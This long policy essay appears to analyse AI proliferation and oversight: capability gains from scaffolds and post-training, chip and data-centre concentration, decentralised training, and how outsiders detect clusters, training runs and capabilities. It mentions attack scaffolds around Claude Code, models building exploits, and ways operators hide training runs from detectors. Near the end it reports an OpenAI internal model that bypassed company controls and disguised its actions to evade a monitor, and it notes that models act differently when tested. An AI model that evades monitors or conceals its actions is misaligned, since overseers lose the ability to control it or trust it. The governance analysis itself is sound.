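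The evidence on systems gain includes Big Sleep, a Google project that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown flaw in real software. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to carry out attacks. Scaffolds cost little beyond skilled work and the computing needed to test them, and anyone can use a design once it is published, but they still need a good model. Goemans and colleagues expect simple tools to matter less as models improve, and complex scaffolds to help strong models most. A new scaffold may therefore help this year's open-weight model much more than last year's.

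Asset gain is the hardest to measure, because those who hold restricted assets rarely discuss them. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. They accept that outsiders cannot tell how far this holds in areas such as classified weapons research. Unlike a published scaffold, a secret dataset helps only its owner, so asset gain concentrates capability in governments.

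The lead author and most of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind. Existing rules on frontier models cover the company, so they have an interest in rules that share responsibility with those who build on its models. But their evidence for each kind of gain comes mostly from other people's published results, and they still want developers to test models before release.

### When public weights are expensive to use

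Using more computation at inference lets a weaker model do more, but it makes each use more expensive. Ord argues that if progress comes mainly from longer inference, published or stolen weights become less valuable, since whoever has them must still pay for the computing.

By one estimate, ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. A hundredfold increase in inference would then be worth roughly a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining, if the method still works at that scale. Gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. When each copy of the model uses a hundred times the compute, a given stock of chips can also run only a hundredth as many copies.

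Longer computation can make a capability too expensive for mass use while someone planning a single attack that involves few tasks can still afford it. GLM-5.3 costs $0.68 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. With a hundred times as much computing, each task would cost $68. A business with a million tasks would pay $68 million instead of $680,000 and might give up, but a person who needed ten answers would pay only $680.

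Ord makes this exception, citing information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Hacking may be a better example. Ord observes that extra computing helps most where one can objectively verify a solution, and an exploit is far easier to verify than a plan for growing a pathogen.

He also assumes that the extra computing happens when people use the model. Developers can instead run a model for a long time, keep its best outputs and train a new model on them. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 partly on the output of many runs of o1. The developer pays for the long computation once, and users of the new model get some of the benefit in short, cheap answers. If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, running costs do little to limit its spread.

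### Models small enough for a personal computer

In contrast to Ord, Prateek Puri of RAND argues in *Small models, big threats* that controls aimed at large amounts of computing will miss a growing class of harms, because models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can already cause them and run on ordinary hardware. They can run on such hardware partly because of quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. A model of 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

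Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach each level of performance. The size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in one year, and the size needed also fell at every other level he examined. The highest score was only 52%, so his data cover modest abilities, and he acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to these tests.

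He then estimated how much hardware a harmful campaign would need. He chose real cases of disinformation, targeted fraudulent emails, voice cloning and faked images, and broke each into the text, pictures and sound it required. He measured the computing needed to produce each piece on an older Nvidia chip, then simulated many versions of every campaign. Most versions needed no more than a single chip that American export controls did not cover. Ten such chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing than his highest estimate for any campaign.

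He also measured the computing needed for several legitimate jobs, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls. Each job needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the legitimate work.

The weakest step is the assumption that small models are good enough, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. The evidence is reasonable for persuasion and impersonation. In one experiment he cites, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. But these campaigns are very different from building a browser exploit or a biological weapon. GLM-5.3-Flash, the small model that built an exploit in Anthropic's demonstration, has 320 billion parameters, over ten times Puri's limit. If the size required for that kind of skill also fell tenfold a year, a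 model under his limit could match it in a little over a year. His tests included no hacking, so this is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong.

### Cheap tokens and cheap results

The price of using AI has fallen very quickly by some measures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the price per token of models that reach a given level of performance falls 50-fold each year. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, in the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance. Puri's comparison of two OpenAI models gives an even slower fall of roughly fourfold a year. GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, and GPT-4.1, a comparable model from two years later, cost about a fifteenth of that. In August 2026, Zhu looked at the price per completed task and found that the trend depends on which period one chooses.

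These figures can differ so much because a token is only an ingredient. If a user can recognise a success and simply try again after a failure, the average cost of a result is

cost per result = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

The cost of using a model depends on how many tokens it writes as well as the price per token. On Z.ai's own programming test, GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task and completed 34.5% of the tasks. At $4.40 per million output tokens, that is $0.33 per attempt and $0.96 per completed task, excluding input tokens. Claude Fable 5 wrote 57,000 tokens per task and completed 39.5%. GLM-5.3 therefore needed about one and a half times as many tokens per completed task, which offsets part of its price advantage.

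Newer models can also cost more to use than the ones they replace. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.3 scores seven points higher than GLM-5.2 but costs 55% more per task ($0.68, up from $0.44). Claude Opus 5 scores three points higher than GLM-5.3 and costs $2.34 per task. Always using the best model may therefore get more expensive, even though the price of a fixed level of performance falls each year.

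Advertised prices may also be lower than the cost of running a model. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea calls Z.ai's commercial position "completely unsustainable" and expects its inference costs and losses to rise. An attacker who avoids Z.ai's servers and rents chips to run the weights privately would pay the full cost and, with only a few tasks to run, would leave expensive hardware idle much of the time.

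The formula also leaves out the consequences of failure, such as setting off an alarm on a live network or losing weeks of laboratory work. Where those consequences are serious, a low success rate matters more than the price of a token.

When a model's success rate is zero, it produces no result at any price per token. The open-weight models that AISI and CAISI tested in July produced no full browser exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeds in 12% of attempts at about $17 each, so a working exploit costs roughly $140. This change came far more from two months of post-training than from any fall in token prices.

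## Centralisation: who holds the chips, the clusters and the models

Further training, distillation and longer computation all require a good existing model, which somebody has to train on many chips. A few factories make those chips, and a few companies pay for the largest data centres, but copies of the finished weights may be stored on thousands of disks. Whether AI is centralised, and whether it is becoming more or less so, therefore depends on whether one looks at chip production, data centres, developers or copies of models.

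### Chip production

Chipmaking depends on very few companies, among them TSMC and ASML. Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to each processor. A country that wanted its own supply would have to replace all of these companies. Somebody might one day make AI chips without enormous plants, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely soon because new methods of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

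He concludes that governments could track new chips from the factory much more easily than they could find chips already sold. Concentrated production therefore offers control over future chips but little over the large existing stock. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world total at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, weighting each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Governments could also make the problem worse by stockpiling chips before an expected ban on advanced training.

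### Large data centres and the chips outside them

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and passed 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. It counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or operator. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

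Few companies can afford to compete at this scale. The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, together spent $224 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. Quartz (2026) reported in May that projections for 2026 ranged from $600 billion to $700 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

Even so, no single site holds much of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's December study put the largest at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the 15.7 million total. It would take more than 50 sites of that size to hold the total, and the real number must be considerably higher because most sites are smaller. Barnett says the vast majority of AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. That may well be true, but there are probably still too many for a small team of inspectors to visit regularly.

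Outsiders have located only part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites it tracks held 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Much of the other 74% could be in large sites that Epoch AI has not yet catalogued, rather than in small clusters. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few that are bigger than those it tracks.

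The number of chips outside large sites matters more than their share of the total. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 60 million chips while the share outside large sites fell from 10% to 5%, computing would be more centralised by the usual measure, but the number of chips outside would have risen from 2 million to 3 million. Barnett makes the same point about regulation, arguing that even if most hardware is easy to track, the rest may be enough for a large unmonitored training run.

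That run need not use many chips by today's standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 reportedly took 2.8 million GPU hours, or about 1,200 chips running for 100 days. If DeepSeek actually used five times as many chips, the total would be about 6,000. One per cent of the 20.2 million chips sold would be 202,000, roughly the number in the world's largest data centre in February 2025.

Smuggling can put chips where governments cannot track them. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and buyers there have a strong reason to evade the controls. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may lack the formal records that financial investigators and supply-chain analysts rely on. Missing records also make any estimate of the number of smuggled chips very rough, but the DeepSeek-V3 figures suggest that even a few thousand are enough to cause concern.

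Moonshot allegedly used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, though the allegation is disputed. If it is true, even a perfect count of the chips inside China would have missed the ones in Thailand. One would also need to know who was using chips in other countries.

### Developers

In the hacking tests of 2026, the strongest models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the best open-weight models came from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Even a generous list of companies at the frontier or within a year of it would probably have about a dozen names, including Google, Meta, the makers of Grok and several other Chinese companies. The leading group has stayed small, but other developers have moved closer to it.

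A developer can use a data centre it does not own. Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites lists SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, as the owner of Colossus 1 and its competitor Anthropic as the user. Owners of large clusters can therefore serve more developers without building new clusters, and they can also turn developers away. As a result, control over hardware is somewhat more concentrated than one would infer from a list of models.

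Developers without such backing can now train quite large models if somebody gives them the chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes what the non-profit calls the largest training run ever conducted in full public view. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and will learn from 18 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

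or about an eighth of GPT-4's training compute. Open Athena expects to finish pretraining on 1 December 2026. The computing came as a gift from the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife. The number of developers can thus grow without making them any less dependent on the few suppliers of chips.

### Why developers train in one place

The remaining physical reason to centralise training is communication between chips. The chips in a training run work in groups, and in the simplest arrangement each group holds a complete copy of the model. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of the changes to each weight that would have improved its predictions. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same changes to their copies. No group can start its next batch until the slowest group has sent its gradient.

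A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so the lists are very long. Epoch AI's December study works out what would happen if somebody trained a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. With 32 bits per number, and time to both send and receive, one exchange would take

2 × (6.71 × 10¹¹) × 32 / (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 716,000 seconds

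or about eight days. Training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years. Inside a data centre, according to Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, links can carry up to 800 gigabits per second. A single link of that speed would complete the same exchange in under a minute, and a cluster can use many links at once.

Training on more chips means moving more data every second, even in one building. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology nobody could efficiently complete a training run of more than 2 × 10²⁸ operations in three months. That limit is about 40 times the largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, so for now developers have little reason to change how they train.

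### Training separately and merging the results

Researchers have found that the copies do not need to stay identical at every step. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site m trains by itself on its own share of the text for H steps, and ends up with slightly different weights, θ_m.
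3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They all apply the average to θ_old, and start again from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and training raises it to 1.20 at one site and 1.10 at another. The average increase is 0.15, so both sites continue from 1.15. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum, which gives much better models than plain averaging.

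Sites that merge their work every 500 steps exchange only a five-hundredth as much data, and in the original experiments this reduced performance only slightly. Later versions save more. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, so training continues during the transfer. SparseLoCo, a related method, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and stores each at very low precision. It keeps whatever it has not sent and adds most of it to the next round.

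All these versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement. A central program merges updates as soon as a minimum number of sites have reported, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and lets late sites catch up. Google simulated 2.4 million chips that broke down at realistic intervals. The chips spent 40% of their time on useful work when they all trained in lockstep, and 86% when divided into 16 independent groups. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that in tests with its Gemma 4 models, the method matched the benchmark performance of ordinary training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another test, in which a model of 12 billion parameters was trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

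Google's stated reason for spreading a training run over several sites is reliability. Electricity supply is another motive. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they resort to this. A company that uses several of its own sites does not share control of the run with anyone, so the number of sites per run could rise while the number of developers stays the same.

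Training at separate sites is also less efficient. As more sites take part, their copies of the model drift further apart and each merger achieves less. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting training compute by a third. Epoch AI calculates that if that trend continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need about six times as much compute as one at a single site. Nobody has tested the method with close to that many sites.

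### The largest public run

Covenant-72B took more compute to train than any other model that separate participants have trained together over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed, with about 17 in an average round and never more than 20. None of them needed prior approval. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model's predictions and selected the best ones, and a blockchain network called Bittensor handled the rewards.

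Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips spent roughly 94.5% of the time computing. INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model that Prime Intellect trained in a similar way in 2024, needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of training. Lidin and colleagues compressed each update more than 146-fold and exchanged updates only every 30 steps. Together, these measures reduced the data each participant had to send by a factor of more than 4,000.

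Covenant-72B performed comparably to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. It did better on two of seven tests and worse on the other five, mostly by a few points. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and LLaMA-2-70B on 2 trillion, so Covenant-72B used a little over half as much compute, though better data may account for some of the saving. The experiment shows that slow connections need not ruin a model of this size, but they could still harm one a hundred times larger.

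Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, points out that about 20 participants with eight GPUs each makes only about 160 chips, whereas frontier models train on tens or hundreds of thousands. The difference in training compute is similarly large:

| Training run | Operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Open Athena's 535-billion-parameter model, when finished | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
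| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 80 |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's largest published estimate | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

The reports about Grok 4 that Ord cites imply a lower figure, nearer 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that is still about 400 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. At the early 2024 price, renting Covenant-72B's compute would have cost about $480,000. A moderately rich individual could have rented it in an ordinary data centre with far less trouble.

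It was also hard for ordinary people to join, even though they needed no approval. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz says that each participant needed an eight-GPU machine costing about $50 an hour, and that almost no one could join. Every participant had to hold the whole model, so the model could be no larger than the smallest machine could hold. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model between participants, so that someone with a single GPU can hold a small part of it. This requires much more communication between machines, and the company reports training at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

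Orion-100B, which Cruz calls the largest run of its kind, is the largest only by parameter count, at 100 billion. Macrocosmos stopped it because of cost after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. By then it had used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The run showed that the system works but did not produce a useful model. The figures for the run come from Macrocosmos itself.

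### Whether dispersed training could catch up

The compute used in the largest internet-based training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's December study. That is roughly 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the largest internet-based runs would use as much compute as frontier models after about five and a half years.

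Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training networks will reach the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the chips. It compared them with other projects that pool many people's computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. That much money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI hardware, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI infers from these comparisons that the training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that their present rate of growth could last another three to six years.

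Growth in 2026 seems to have been slower than the trend. Covenant-72B was announced in March, and at 20-fold growth a year, a run about seven times its size should have appeared by November. Instead, the team behind Covenant-72B left the Bittensor network. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the plan that followed. In August the same part of the network completed a model of only 10 billion parameters, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*. Participants took turns trying to improve the best version so far rather than training it jointly, and 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded. A few months are too short to establish that growth has ended, but the events show how much such projects depend on a few organisers.

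Clark thinks that distributed training could transfer power from a few companies to a "larger federated collective", but only if it catches up with the frontier. It could reach a fixed level of capability much sooner. By the rough estimate given earlier, the base model of GLM-5.3 would have taken about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, only about 14 times as many as Covenant-72B. If distributed runs returned to growing 20-fold a year, they would reach that size in less than a year, and better training methods would shorten the time further. The participants would still need good data and post-training skill comparable to Z.ai's to turn such a base into a model that can write exploits.

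A single well-funded developer could also disperse its training to avoid the rules that apply to large clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a computer model to conclude that such a developer could use dispersed hardware to exceed the compute thresholds in existing laws, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. The result is a large extrapolation, because most of the runs he modelled are far larger than any that researchers have tried on dispersed hardware, although he generally assumed that the methods would work less well at larger scales.

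### Copies of weights

Someone who can get what they want from published weights doesn't need dispersed training. According to Rahman, Llama 3.1 405B took more training compute than any other openly published model. Anyone who downloads it gets the result of a training run about 80 times the size of Covenant-72B's without supplying any chips. Dispersed training would matter to such a person only if companies stopped publishing the weights of capable models, or if governments prevented anyone from training such models in large data centres.

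Copies are by far the least centralised of the four, and there is no reliable count. Every download adds at least one, and people can copy a download again without telling anyone. A terabyte of storage and a few GPUs are enough to store and run one. If a machine like those in the Covenant project is sufficient, running it would cost about $50 an hour. Copies of closed weights are probably much rarer, but a single theft could allow them to spread too.

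Access to large clusters still limits how much anyone can do with a copy of a model. A small group with a few GPUs can run one or a few instances of a model and work on a small number of targets. The group would need far more hardware to attack a hundred thousand targets at once, or to run a large research programme with AI systems doing the work, and it would probably have to rent or steal that hardware from someone who owns a large site. The centralisation of chips therefore gives some protection against very large-scale harm, but very little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

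## Observability: what outsiders and developers can see

The concentration of chips in a few hands helps regulators only if they can find out what the owners do with the chips. An observer may locate a data centre without recognising a training run inside it, know about a training run without knowing what the resulting model can do, or know what the model can do without knowing who is using it. Whether AI is observable therefore has to be answered separately for hardware, training runs, capability and use.

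### Hardware

Large data centres are hard to hide, and researchers with no official powers have found many of them. Epoch AI first learns of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or older databases, according to its *Methodology*. Its researchers then check satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They also use air-quality permits, which owners normally need because diesel generators pollute the air. These permits give at least the number of generators and the capacity of each.

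Cooling equipment reveals the size of a site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. A cooling unit's type and the number and size of its fans indicate its capacity. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which led to an estimate of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building implied about 212. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

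Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it has been able to check only two estimates against a known cooling capacity, and it tuned its model partly on the reference data it uses to judge the errors, so its errors could be larger for unfamiliar designs. It first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

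The method works even in countries that offer no help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was cleared. The researchers used coloured streaks over turning fans, condensed water vapour and parked cars to judge which buildings were running. They estimate that the site had 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026.

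By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The March figure was 26%, but that was a share of all chips sold, so the change of measure may explain some of the increase. Epoch AI says the list could be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

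### The size at which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked at what happens to each method of detection as sites get smaller:

| Size of site | Approximate power | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
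| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

One paper concludes that outsiders can find most sites of at least 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one test of a program that classifies satellite images, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

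Epoch AI's coverage weakens below 100 megawatts, a threshold ten times higher than the program's. This is probably because the program only has to label a picture, whereas Epoch AI has to learn that a site exists before it knows where to point a satellite. A government searching a whole country would also have to find the sites first.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most businesses, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have counted 137 such mines. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check. But a load of 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out among those of millions of commercial customers. A state could also avoid the public grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements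 About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply.

Inconspicuous sites can also hold more and more computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in chips' energy efficiency at about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues for five years, a 10-megawatt site will hold over 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inconspicuous sites are already large enough to matter, since 1,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's reported training run in about four months.

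Sales records cover chips in sites of every size, but they show who bought a chip, not where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold, Epoch AI has traced all but about 4.5 million to a particular company. They think investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and any real one is probably much smaller, because the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

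Customs figures can show signs of chip smuggling, but not where the chips are used. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, so $3 billion would equip about 115 megawatts, or a dozen sites each near the 10-megawatt limit.

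*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining several sources of evidence. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' documents can point to an undeclared site, which inspectors can then visit. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

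### Training runs

The capacity of a site says little about what its owner has trained there. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger is 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the chips' theoretical peak. At a third of that speed, which allows for the usual losses, 10²⁶ operations would take about 22 days:

10²⁶ / (⅓ × 1.6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁶ seconds

The site could have completed several such runs in a year, but its fans and parked cars would look the same if it had spent the year answering customers' questions. Even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing and often keep the arrangements secret.

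A power meter on the site's supply cable might be enough to distinguish training from other work. Chips in a training run calculate together and then exchange their results, about once a second, and the site's power consumption rises and falls with this cycle. Answering users' questions has no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

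Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways for an operator to hide a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector. At its most effective, this hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, training this way also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same performance.

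All the power data were simulated. The detector would also react to other machinery with a similar rhythm, and it can reveal a training run but not the run's size or the model it will produce. Above all, somebody has to install the meter and protect it from the operator. The method could help inspectors only at sites they already know about.

### Missing figures for training compute

Regulators and other outsiders depend mainly on a closed model's developer to tell them how much compute went into training it, and so whether it crossed a compute threshold. In July 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's public data was still Grok 4, a model from 2025. No independent estimate of training compute appears to exist for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

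Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold have the same gap. Epoch AI once projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, but its counts include only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. The counts therefore leave out even very large models if their developers publish too little to support an estimate.

Disclosure had already declined before 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics on which companies revealed least. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the 2025 index changed the questions and added companies that disclose less. But some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest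 scorers, reported 6 × 10²³ operations of training compute for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

Some newer disclosures cover whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calls OpenAI the only frontier developer to have directly reported its total computing capacity over time. That capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's chips, is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on computing for research and development in January 2026, as they prepared to list their shares.

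These totals don't show how much computing went into any single model. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers. Epoch AI also found that most research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai went to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. A company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time.

Outsiders can learn more about the training of open-weight models than of closed ones, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded file and use that count to estimate pretraining compute, as with GLM-5.3. But the estimate also depends on the number of training tokens, which comes from the developer, and it leaves out post-training, when GLM-5.3 gained its skill at writing exploits.

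Even if two developers do the same work and report it honestly, their totals could differ depending on what they count. Epoch AI gives the example of phi-4, for which generating training text with another model made up about 25% of the pretraining budget. Some developers also train separate models to score answers during reinforcement learning.

### Capability

Testing a model directly avoids having to infer its capability from compute, but a test can become too easy for the best models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already "at least 16 hours". Such a result sets a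 minimum but does not show how far above it a model is, so two models with very different capabilities could get the same result.

Rare successes are easy to miss for a different reason. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a tester who makes five attempts, as AISI did on its narrow hacking tasks, has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who makes 70 attempts has a 76% chance. The tester could reasonably report that the model failed at a task that an attacker could still get it to do.

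Giving a model more time per attempt also changes its test results, as it did for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on exploit tasks. So does giving it better tools. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which does significantly better with tools than without. A developer testing a model before release can't know what tools people will have built for it a year later. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

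Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. In a November 2026 trial summarised in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own daily work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model can do a long, untidy job, and most plans to cause large-scale harm would require that kind of work.

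Outsiders have even less information about models that developers have not released, including those already in use internally. They cannot test these models without the developer's consent, and public benchmarks do not cover them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had temporarily suspended access to a model in internal use that had bypassed some of the company's controls. In a separate case the model had disguised its actions to evade a monitor. Outsiders learned of this because OpenAI chose to report it. Barnett warns that, unless governments set up ways to see into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. He would require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and would protect employees who speak out.

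Some outsiders get early or special access. AISI has tested models in configurations that no customer can buy. But unless a law requires otherwise, a developer decides which of its models to share and when, so testers can't be sure they have seen the most capable one.

### Use

The developer of a closed model can log requests and ban users, but it may not recognise misuse in time. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude only after more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Developers see accounts rather than people, so they struggle to recognise a user who spreads a project over many accounts and makes harmless-looking requests from each.

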